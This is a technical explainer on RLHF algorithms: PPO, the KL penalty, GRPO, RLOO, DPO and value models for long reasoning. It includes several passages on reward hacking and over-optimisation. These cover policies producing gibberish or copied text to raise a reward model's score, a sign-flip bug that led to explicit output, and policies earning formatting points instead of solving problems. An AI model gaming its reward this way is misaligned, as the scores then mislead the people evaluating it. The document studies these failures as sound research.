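Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% (±3) of comparisons, and in 71% (±4) when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Labellers who had supplied no training data had similar preferences. On tasks where the answer should come only from the prompt, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of responses, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

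These comparisons with GPT-3 measure the combined effect of supervised fine-tuning and PPO. A fairer test of the PPO stage is the comparison with the largest model that had only supervised fine-tuning, which InstructGPT won 73% of the time. This is strong evidence that training against the reward model helped, but it doesn't show that PPO was the best algorithm, because Ouyang and colleagues did not compare it with another reinforcement learning method.

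### Details that affect stability

InstructGPT's value model started as a copy of the reward model. Huang and colleagues did the same in 2024 and argue that this improves the policy's first gradients. Zheng and colleagues compared starting from the reward model with starting from the fine-tuned language model and found that both converged to similar results. Training the value model for a while before the policy made the run more stable, so the benefit seems to come from having reasonable value predictions at the start.

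Zheng and colleagues tested several ways of rescaling rewards on a seven-billion-parameter Chinese model. Dividing by a running standard deviation made no visible difference, although Engstrom and colleagues had found it important on robot tasks. Also subtracting the mean and clipping the result stabilised training, but long enough runs still drifted toward collapse. In the summarisation replication, rescaling the rewards within each minibatch to a common spread led to shorter summaries that the judge rated lower.

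Both settings in the table above take fewer than ten gradient steps per batch, and longer responses may need even fewer. Li and colleagues trained on math problems with responses of thousands of tokens. Their early runs used 2 to 16 updates per batch and failed, with the policy's entropy either collapsing toward zero or continuing to rise. When they took a single gradient step on each full batch, training remained stable for hundreds of steps, even though clipping never acts on the first step.

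The reward model is trained only on its output at the end-of-text token, so its outputs at other tokens are meaningless. In one example from the replication, the score was 0.65 at the end-of-text token and between −7 and 0.3 at the other tokens shown. A response that reaches the length limit without an end-of-text token therefore has no valid score. Huang and colleagues give such responses a fixed score of −1, which also trains the policy to finish within the limit. They warn against the common shortcut of also using the end-of-text token to pad short examples, because supervised training then skips that token and the model may never learn to stop.

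Dropout causes problems for PPO, as it does for TRPO. It makes the probability ratios differ from 1 before any update and makes the estimated distance from the reference model unreliable, so Huang and colleagues disable it throughout.

A rising reward does not guarantee that training is working. Zheng and colleagues found that the reward and training loss looked normal even as the policy collapsed into long, repetitive patterns that people did not prefer. They could detect the problem from the response length, the divergence from the reference model and the probability the policy assigned to its own text. Two of Huang and colleagues' runs with one billion parameters reached a higher penalised reward than the others, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to human ones less than 20% of the time. Some of the summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces. The reward models of that size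 agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, which is worse than chance, while those with 6.9 billion parameters agreed on 77%. The best policy of the larger size won nearly 80% of its comparisons with human summaries.

### What recent pipelines use

According to the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), PPO dominated early large-scale RLHF because it could use a learned reward while controlling how far the policy drifted. Published training recipes from 2026 mostly use other methods.

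Several language models are trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or a value model. *Jais 2* (2026), on a family of Arabic-centred models, reports using DPO on more than 200,000 preference pairs. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) applies DPO to its 70-billion-parameter model using a fixed dataset. It then trains both that model and a smaller one with an online version of DPO, which keeps the dataset's prompts but discards its responses.

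Others keep reinforcement learning but drop the value model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares each response with other responses to the same prompt, and *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calls methods of this kind the mainstream choice for RLHF. *Rufus-Air* (2026) is the closest of these recipes to InstructGPT's, since it uses GRPO to maximise a learned reward model's score, with a length penalty. The reward model is openly available, so the developers collected no new human comparisons.

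Some developers have removed the reward model too. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a GRPO variant with rewards from programs that check whether an answer is correct. Mellum2's developers chose this over RLHF because programs could check the answers to all their training prompts and a learned reward model would have added noise. This method can't be used for qualities such as tone or helpfulness, which no program can verify.

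## What does the KL penalty toward the reference model do?

The reference penalty, $\beta_{\text{ref}}$ times KL(policy, reference), makes the best policy a reweighted version of the reference model. Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the response with the highest score.

### The policy that training aims for

The formula for an exact update with a KL(new, old) penalty applies here too, with the score in place of the advantage and the reference model in place of the old policy:

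$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{S(x,y)/\beta_{\text{ref}}}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, derives this optimum with a Lagrange multiplier. Unlike the old policy, the reference model stays fixed, and so does the optimum.

Suppose the reference model gives three responses with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2.

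| β_ref | Optimal probabilities | Average score | KL(policy, reference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74, 0.20, 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.08, 0.22, 0.70 | 1.62 | 2.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.60 |

People usually train language models with small KL coefficients. With InstructGPT's coefficient of 0.02, if one response scores 0.1 higher than another, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the first over the second by $e^5$, about 148. That policy would put nearly all its probability on the responses that the reward model scores highest, including any that it scores too high.

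PPO usually does not reach this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues measured the gap in 2019, using a small version of GPT-2 with a sentiment classifier as the reward. They estimated the best possible reward at each divergence by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by $e^{S/\beta_{\text{ref}}}$. PPO earned clearly less than the optimum after two million training continuations, the length of their main runs, but longer training closed most of the gap.

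### Three purposes

Ziegler and colleagues gave the penalty three purposes. It acts as an entropy bonus, it keeps the policy where the reward model is valid, and it keeps the text coherent and on topic. The first and third follow from splitting the penalty into two terms:

$$-\beta_{\text{ref}}\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy}, \text{reference}) = \beta_{\text{ref}}\, H(\pi) + \beta_{\text{ref}}\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}].$$

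The entropy $H(\pi)$ rewards variety, and the second term rewards text to which the reference model assigns high probability. The second term turned out to be essential. When Ziegler and colleagues trained for positive sentiment without the penalty, the model repeated strings such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily" regardless of the prompt. Replacing the penalty with an ordinary entropy bonus produced different gibberish. The classifier gave both kinds of output a 99.97% probability of being positive.

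The penalty's second purpose is to keep the policy's responses similar to the reference model's, because the reward model learns from those and may be wrong about very different ones. The alternative is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model. On two summarisation tasks, labellers preferred models trained this way 64% and 65% of the time over models trained using only comparisons of the original model's responses. On simpler style tasks, this approach made no difference.

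The style tasks used GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. The model continued excerpts from books for 24 tokens, either in a happy tone or with vivid physical description. Labellers chose the best of four continuations. Fine-tuning with 5,000 such choices per task produced models that labellers preferred to the original in 86% of comparisons for descriptiveness and 88% for sentiment. Four times as much data brought no clear improvement.

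Ziegler and colleagues kept KL(policy, reference) near 6 nats (units of divergence for natural logarithms) for the descriptive task and 10 nats for the sentiment task. For the descriptive task, this is 0.25 nats per token, so a typical sampled token was about 1.3 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. In the tests with the sentiment classifier, increasing the divergence raised the reward but made the text less natural.

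The penalty can't correct a misguided preference among labellers. The summarisation models copied whole sentences from the source in 71% of cases on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labellers still preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of comparisons, respectively. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that labellers were using copying as a quick sign of accuracy. If so, the reward model had learned their preference correctly, and keeping the policy within the range where the reward model is accurate did not prevent the copying.

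### A bug that reversed the reward

Ziegler and colleagues report that a mistaken code change in the same project flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Training then favored negative sentiment "while still regularizing towards natural language", so the penalty's effect can be seen separately from the reward's.

This makes sense if "the reward" means the whole quantity that PPO maximises, which includes the penalty. One flip then reverses the sign of both terms, and the other restores the sign of the penalty. A penalty whose sign stayed flipped would encourage gibberish.

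| Version | Objective | Expected text |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | $S - \beta_{\text{ref}}\,\mathrm{KL}$ | fluent, high-scoring |
| Whole reward flipped | $-S + \beta_{\text{ref}}\,\mathrm{KL}$ | incoherent |
| Whole reward and penalty flipped | $-S - \beta_{\text{ref}}\,\mathrm{KL}$ | fluent, low-scoring |

The last row matches what happened. The instructions had told labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only such text, even when the prompt was innocent. The KL penalty kept the text grammatical but did not prevent the explicit content. The team was asleep and noticed the problem only when training had finished.

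### Steering toward a target divergence

Runs with the same coefficient but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore adjusted the coefficient after every batch:

$$e = \operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \beta_{\text{ref}}\,(1 + 0.1\,e).$$

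If the target is 8 nats and the measured divergence is 12, the relative error is 0.5, which the formula clips to 0.2, so the coefficient rises by 2%. If the divergence stays that high, the coefficient doubles in about 35 batches, which is under 2% of a style run.

The rule that Schulman and colleagues published in 2017 is much more abrupt. It would leave the coefficient unchanged at 12 nats, exactly 1.5 times the target, but double it at 12.1. It also controls the size of a single update, which starts from zero with each batch, so a new coefficient takes full effect at once. But the distance from the reference model builds up over the whole run and responds slowly, so a controller that doubled its coefficient after every batch would probably overshoot before it could measure the result.

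*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) later replaced the factor of 0.1 with 0.2, which cuts the coefficient's doubling time to about 18 batches. De Langis, Koo and Kang (2024), in *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, also used an adaptive coefficient, but still discarded every run that ended above 20 nats. In their experience, larger divergences went with repetitive text that exploited the reward. *Pixelis* (2026) keeps the divergence per token between 0.10 and 0.20 with a controller that also responds to the accumulated error and the latest change in the error.

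### The return to a fixed coefficient

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that most developers have nevertheless gone back to a fixed coefficient. Of the five open-source implementations it compares, including its own, only one had an adaptive controller.

Ivison and colleagues don't explain the change. One likely reason is that a target divergence is no easier to choose than a coefficient. A controller also lowers the coefficient whenever the divergence is below its target, which encourages the policy to move up to the target even if the extra movement brings little reward. With a fixed coefficient, the objective stays the same throughout the run, and the policy stops moving away from the reference model once further movement would increase the penalty more than the score.

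A fixed coefficient still needs tuning. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues found that human ratings were poor with coefficients of 0 and 2 and best at about 0.01 to 0.02. The best value also depends on the reward model. Ivison and colleagues used 0.05 with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, and overall performance dropped considerably at lower values. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, they could use a weaker penalty of 0.0325.

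The best coefficient also depends on the test. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges the responses, the lowest coefficient gave the best score, even though performance on math problems fell. The reward models had learned from GPT-4's preferences, so this test probably shared their biases.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when a policy keeps raising the reward model's score while the quality the score should measure gets worse. Tracking this with human judgments would be expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Smaller proxy reward models were trained on those labels, and PPO then maximised a proxy's score.

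The gold score first rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of KL(policy, reference), it followed the curve

$$d\,(a - b\log d),$$

which peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The constant $a$ was nearly the same for proxies of every size, while $b$ varied smoothly with size. The location of the peak is very sensitive to $b$. If $a = 1$, for example, reducing $b$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from about 20 nats to 106 and raises the best gold score from 1.8 to 3.1.

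More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy reached its peak at almost the same divergence as a smaller one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods, so over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model.

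However, the divergence is a crude measure of how much a policy has exploited a reward model. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes increase the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward, and that a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially. Choosing the best of $n$ responses also reached a given gold score at a much smaller divergence than PPO did.

### Does the penalty do more than stop training early?

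Gao and colleagues varied the penalty coefficient and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the reference model. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to the reference model, with the same gold score that an unpenalised policy had at that distance, so the effect was like stopping the run early. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. The researchers left the penalty out of all their other experiments, but warned that the result might depend heavily on PPO's settings.

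This is compatible with InstructGPT's poor ratings at a coefficient of 0. If a run without a penalty continues past the peak, either adding a penalty that halts the policy sooner or ending the run sooner would improve the final ratings.

How far a policy can usefully move should also depend on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for an idealised case in which the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average gain over the reference model is at most

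$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the permitted divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The best of $n$ normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the average, and always choosing it costs roughly $\log n$ nats. But $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and reveal nothing about the rest. If $p = 1$, then 600 comparisons justify a divergence of about 7 nats and 300,000 justify about 13. Five hundred times as much data raises the limit on the gain by only 37%.

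Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The best gold reward grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$ as predicted, although $\log M$ fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. They picked the best of up to 8,192 responses or reweighted the responses by the exponential formula for the optimum. They did not train a policy, so the prediction remains untested for PPO.

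The theory also explains a plateau in the gold score better than a decline. Its constructions assume the best possible estimate of each reward given the comparisons, and maximising such an estimate never does harm on average. The decline that Gao and colleagues observed must therefore come from reward models whose estimates are worse than their data allow.

Penalising large policy gradients is another way to avoid such errors. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) argues that policies often exploit narrow peaks in the reward, where a small change in the response changes the score a lot. Its method penalises the squared length of the policy gradient, which steers training toward flatter regions. In one run on math problems with a language model as judge, true reward collapsed as the gradient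 grew, and the new penalty prevented the collapse. The penalty also did better than a KL penalty in experiments with learned reward models and rule-based rewards. The theory assumes continuous actions and does not rule out flat regions where the reward is wrong.

Ackermann and colleagues also studied reference resets, which periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. If training found the exact optimum before each reset, $k$ rounds would produce $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{kS/\beta_{\text{ref}}}$, the same policy as a single round with a coefficient of $\beta_{\text{ref}}/k$. In practice, resets led to flatter regions where the reward model was more accurate. The formula for the optimum can't explain this, so the path that training takes also seems to matter.

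### Estimating the divergence

An exact value of KL(policy, reference) would require a sum over every possible response, so implementations estimate it from sampled tokens. Let $\rho$ be the reference model's probability of the sampled token divided by the policy's. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, describe three common estimators, which practitioners call k1, k2 and k3:

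$$k_1 = -\log\rho, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log\rho)^2, \qquad k_3 = \rho - 1 - \log\rho.$$

Suppose the reference model gives two tokens equal probability and the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The true divergence is 0.368.

| Estimator | If the policy samples token 1 | If it samples token 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 |
| k3 | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 |

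PPO implementations also use the KL estimators k1 and k3 to decide when to stop an update early. Both are correct on average, while k2 is biased. k3 is much less noisy than k1 when the two models are close, but in this example they are about equally noisy.

A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, so one can also compute the divergence at each position exactly and sample only the preceding text. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) develops an estimator of this kind and proves that the corresponding gradient estimate is unbiased.

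### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

An estimator can approximate the KL divergence well and still give a poor gradient. Changing the policy affects the estimator's average by changing both the estimate for each response and how often each response occurs. An implementation that adds the estimator to the loss and differentiates it captures only the first effect. One that subtracts the estimator from the reward treats it as a constant, so the policy gradient captures only the second.

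For k1, the first effect averages to zero. Subtracting k1 from the reward, as PPO does in RLHF, therefore gives the correct gradient, while adding it to the loss contributes only noise. GRPO popularised the other common choice, putting k3 in the loss. Tang and Munos show that for a single decision this gives the gradient of KL(reference, policy) instead of KL(policy, reference). Training then moves toward a different optimum, $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\beta_{\text{ref}}/(\lambda - S)$, where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1.

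*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested the four combinations of k1 and k3 on math problems, using two models with seven and eight billion parameters. The table shows its results alongside the gradients from the two-token example. Each gradient is the rate at which the penalty rises with the log-odds of the first token, so a positive value means the penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference model.

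| Version | Policy at 0.6 | Policy at 0.9 | Training in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward (correct) | 0.097 | 0.198 | stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | often unstable |
| k2 in the loss (correct) | 0.097 | 0.198 | not tested |
| k3 in the loss | 0.100 | 0.400 | stable |
| k3 in the reward | −0.003 | −0.202 | partial or complete collapse |

When the reward includes the k3 estimate of the KL divergence, the penalty's gradient is the correct one, that of KL(policy, reference), minus the gradient of KL(reference, policy). These two gradients nearly cancel when the policy is close to the reference model. At larger distances, the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference model, which probably explains the collapse.

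Of the two stable versions, k1 in the reward did better on every test. With a coefficient of 0.05, the Qwen model's scores were on average 6% higher in relative terms than with the other version on math, and 19% higher on physics, chemistry and biology questions outside the training domain. For the Llama model, the gain was larger on math (16%) than on the other subjects (4%).

In a long response, each token influences which tokens follow, and so affects the divergence at later positions. Tang and Munos show that a loss computed separately for each token ignores this influence, even if its gradient is right for that token. A penalty in the reward can include it, because each token's advantage depends on later rewards. This holds only for responses generated by the current policy. Shah and colleagues note that all four versions they tested are biased once the policy has moved away from the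 one that generated the responses.

### Training with checkable answers

Much recent training on math and code uses programs to check answers, and some of it drops the reference penalty. Ackermann and colleagues cite GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples. They say this is because the penalty slows training and may not improve performance.

Two of the penalty's original purposes also matter less when a program checks the final answer. The program does not become less accurate when the policy moves away from the reference model, and incoherent text rarely leads to a correct answer. Shah and colleagues found that weaker penalties gave better math results when the training data was fresh. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory the reference model would use.

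Keeping some safeguard is most justified when the reward depends on more than correctness. Ackermann and colleagues warn that removing the penalty is risky with learned reward models and with language models as judges. Even rule-based rewards often include points for formatting the answer a particular way, and a policy can learn to earn those points at the expense of solving the problem.

The penalty can also stabilise asynchronous training, in which the policy learns from responses that earlier versions of it generated. Shah and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model asynchronously on an arithmetic puzzle. Training was unstable without a penalty but stable with a coefficient of only 0.005, using either the k1 estimator in the reward or the k3 estimator in the loss. In this setting, the penalty limited the harm from old data, which is normally the purpose of clipping.

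## Do language models need the full PPO algorithm?

Besides dropping the reference penalty, developers have simplified PPO for language models by removing the value model, clipping and even the sampling of new responses during training. For short responses scored by a reward model, training can work well without the value model or clipping. On long reasoning tasks a value model can still help, but not with PPO's usual settings. Training only on a fixed set of old responses has usually done worse than well-tuned PPO.

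### GRPO: comparing responses with one another

Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to avoid the memory and computation that a value model requires. Removing the value model would cut the earlier memory estimate for four seven-billion-parameter models from 252 GB to 140 GB. They also point out that an accurate value model is hard to train, because it must make a prediction at every token but usually only the last token gets a score.

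GRPO replaces the value model's prediction with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt:

1. The old policy generates a group of $G$ responses to each prompt.
2. A reward model or a program gives each response a reward $R_i$.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. The result is the advantage of every token in that response:
$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$
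4. The policy takes gradient steps on PPO's clipped objective, with the same probability ratio for each token. GRPO puts the reference penalty in the loss instead of the reward.

Suppose a model answers a math problem four times and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If all four responses had the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from that prompt.

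Shao and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 math questions, with 64 responses per question. The model scored 88.2% on GSM8K, which has grade-school problems, and 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. It did better on every test than the supervised model it started from. They took only one gradient step after each round of sampling, so the clipping in the formula had no effect.

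Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts, as Qi, Zhou and Lee point out in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026). A correct response has an advantage of 7.9 if it is the only correct one in a group of 64, but 1 if half the group is correct. The variant Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean without dividing, which makes these advantages 0.98 and 0.5.

### REINFORCE: removing clipping as well

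REINFORCE (1992) is the plain policy gradient, without a probability ratio or clipping. In *Back to Basics* (2024), Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues applied it to preference training by treating a whole response as one action. The algorithm multiplies the gradient of the response's log-probability by the response's reward minus a baseline, such as the average of all rewards so far.

Their preferred version, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), samples several responses to each prompt and uses the average reward of the other responses as each response's baseline. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the first response's baseline is 1/3 and its advantage is 2/3, while the second response's advantage is −2/3. Because a response doesn't affect its own baseline, the gradient estimate is unbiased, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) also notes. For a given group size, RLOO's advantages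 are a constant multiple of Dr. GRPO's, so the two methods differ little on the first gradient step.

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that PPO's safeguards suit policies that start out nearly random. A fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so its gradients are less noisy and its updates less likely to be destructive. They support this with three observations from PPO runs on language models with about seven billion parameters:

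- Clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time on average.
- Turning off clipping for both the policy and the value model did no harm and slightly improved the reward.
- Of the four values of $\lambda$ they tried in generalized advantage estimation, 1 gave the highest reward, followed by 0.95, 0.5 and 0. Reducing noise at the cost of bias therefore did not pay.

They then compared complete methods on summaries of Reddit posts and on a dialogue dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. The table shows how often GPT-4 chose a method's output over the dataset's response.

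| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| REINFORCE with average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO without clipping or ratio, λ = 1 | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

RLOO did best throughout, and even REINFORCE with a simple baseline beat PPO. However, PPO did suspiciously badly on dialogue, where its Llama responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with about 60 for RLOO. This suggests that something went wrong in PPO's training. On the same Reddit task, Huang and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter PPO model won nearly 80% of its comparisons with human summaries, though with GPT-3.5 as the judge. The RLOO study is good evidence that REINFORCE-style training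 works for short responses, but the margins it reports over PPO are probably too large.

An earlier alternative, proposed by Zhu and colleagues in 2023, kept the value model but replaced the clipped objective with a squared error that pulls each token's log-probability toward a target based on its advantage. With models of up to seven billion parameters, this method earned more reward than PPO from the same number of samples and was less prone to sudden drops in performance.

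### DPO: training on fixed preference pairs

DPO removes reinforcement learning altogether. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the formula for the best policy under a reference penalty, $\pi^* = \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{S/\beta_{\text{ref}}}/Z$. Solving it for the score gives $S = \beta_{\text{ref}}\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta_{\text{ref}}\log Z$. A reward model's predicted preference depends only on the difference between two scores, so the unknown $Z$ cancels. The policy can therefore take the place of the reward model in the usual preference loss:

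$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad d = \beta_{\text{ref}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right],$$

where $y_w$ is the response that people preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. If $\beta_{\text{ref}} = 0.1$ and the two log-ratios are 2 and −3, then $d = 0.5$ and the policy implicitly predicts the preference with 62% confidence. The gradient raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a weight proportional to the remaining 38%. Pairs that the policy already ranks correctly with high confidence thus have little effect. Training needs only the policy and the reference model, and generates no text.

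Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue, in tests on models of up to six billion parameters. Two studies from 2024 then compared the methods more carefully, and PPO did better in both.

Ivison and colleagues trained 13-billion-parameter models with both PPO and DPO on each of five preference datasets and tested them on 11 benchmarks. PPO had the higher average on every dataset, but only by 0.7 points overall. It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding, 2.3 higher on safety and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. The whole safety gain came from one dataset, on which DPO had made the model much less safe. The data mattered far more than the algorithm, since DPO's average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

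*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) points out that DPO's loss depends only on responses in the dataset, so the loss can fall while probability moves to responses that nobody has compared. In a small artificial problem, DPO raised the probability of one such response from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO samples from the current policy, so the reference penalty acts on the responses the policy generates.

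The gap was largest on programming problems. Xu and colleagues used test cases to compute the reward for PPO and to label pairs of programs for DPO. They also tested iterative DPO, which repeatedly generates new responses, labels them and trains on the resulting pairs. The table shows the share of problems that 34-billion-parameter Code Llama models solved, with five attempts on the APPS benchmark and ten submissions on CodeContests.

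| Method | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.6% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| DPO | not tested | not tested | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

PPO needed careful tuning to perform well. With batches of 64 and unnormalised advantages, it solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems, less than half as many as the model it started from. Normalising the advantages raised this to 38.1%, using larger batches raised it further to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%. Even tuned PPO did not beat supervised fine-tuning with the smallest model, which had seven billion parameters.

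Sampling new responses during training accounts for at least part of PPO's lead over DPO. On a safety dataset, a model trained with DPO on existing pairs gave safe responses 72% of the time. Four rounds of iterative DPO from the same starting model raised this to 99.9%, about the same as PPO's 99.5%, although PPO's responses were more helpful. Shao and colleagues tested the effect of new responses without PPO or DPO, by fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct answers to math problems. Training on answers from the current policy worked no better at first than training on answers from the original model, but it worked much better later, when the two models had diverged.

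These studies used models that are now old, so the size of PPO's lead is a poor guide to current models. Some of the 2026 recipes described earlier still use DPO for preference data, in one case with newly generated responses.

### Credit for individual steps

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If a model makes an error, notices it and still reaches the right answer, GRPO reinforces the error along with the correction. A value model can in principle tell them apart. Suppose it predicts the chance of a correct final answer before each of three steps, and the answer earns a reward of 1:

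| Step | Predicted chance | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 1 | GRPO, half the group correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an error | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Corrects it | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 |
| States the answer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

With $\lambda = 0$, only the error gets a negative advantage. With $\lambda = 1$, the advantage is the final reward minus the prediction, so every step in a correct response has a positive advantage as long as the predictions stay below 1. The value model then mainly reduces noise, by giving less weight to steps taken when success was already likely. Assigning credit more precisely to individual steps requires a lower $\lambda$, which makes the advantages depend more on the value model's predictions.

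Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, doubt that a value model is reliable on long reasoning tasks. A reasoning model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so it is hard to predict from a partial response whether the final answer will be right. They trained the DeepSeek-R1 models with GRPO and separately compared GRPO with PPO on the MATH benchmark, using a model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion were active for each token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with $\lambda = 0.95$, the default in most open-source implementations, but came close to it with $\lambda = 1$.

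Most of GRPO's lead in that comparison therefore came from one badly chosen setting. Guo and colleagues still consider GRPO more practical, because PPO needs this extra tuning and more memory and computation for its value model.

### Why long responses are difficult for the value model

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trace PPO's failures on long chains of thought (written-out reasoning) to two problems. One is how the value model is initialized. Developers often copy it from a reward model, whose scores are meaningful only at the end of a response, so its initial predictions for partial responses are wrong. With $\lambda$ below 1, these errors enter the advantages, and the policy can stop producing long reasoning before the value model's predictions improve.

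The other problem is that the final reward fades as it passes back through the response. Its weight in the first token's advantage is roughly $\lambda^L$ for a response of $L$ tokens:

| Response length | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1 − 1/(0.4L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 8% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.004% | 8% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 8% |

A fixed $\lambda$ below 1 also slows the value model's training. The usual target for an early token then consists mostly of the model's own earlier predictions, so information about the final reward takes many updates to reach the value estimate for that token.

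Yuan and colleagues' solution, VC-PPO, first trains the value model on responses from the unchanged initial policy. It also uses separate values of $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages and the value model's targets. VC-PPO did significantly better than ordinary PPO on competition math, programming and graduate-level science questions, and both changes were important. According to Qi and colleagues, a 2025 successor called VAPO combined these ideas with a $\lambda$ that rises with response length, as in the last column of the table.

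### Open-Reasoner-Zero

Setting $\lambda = 1$ everywhere is a simpler solution. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, trained Qwen2.5 base models of 7 and 32 billion parameters this way with PPO. They used about 129,000 math and reasoning problems, a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and no reference penalty. On the smaller model, training with $\lambda = 0.95$ was slower and less stable than with $\lambda = 1$. The table compares their larger model with one that DeepSeek had trained with GRPO from the same base model.

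| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 32B (PPO) | 48.1% | 92.2% | 55.5% |
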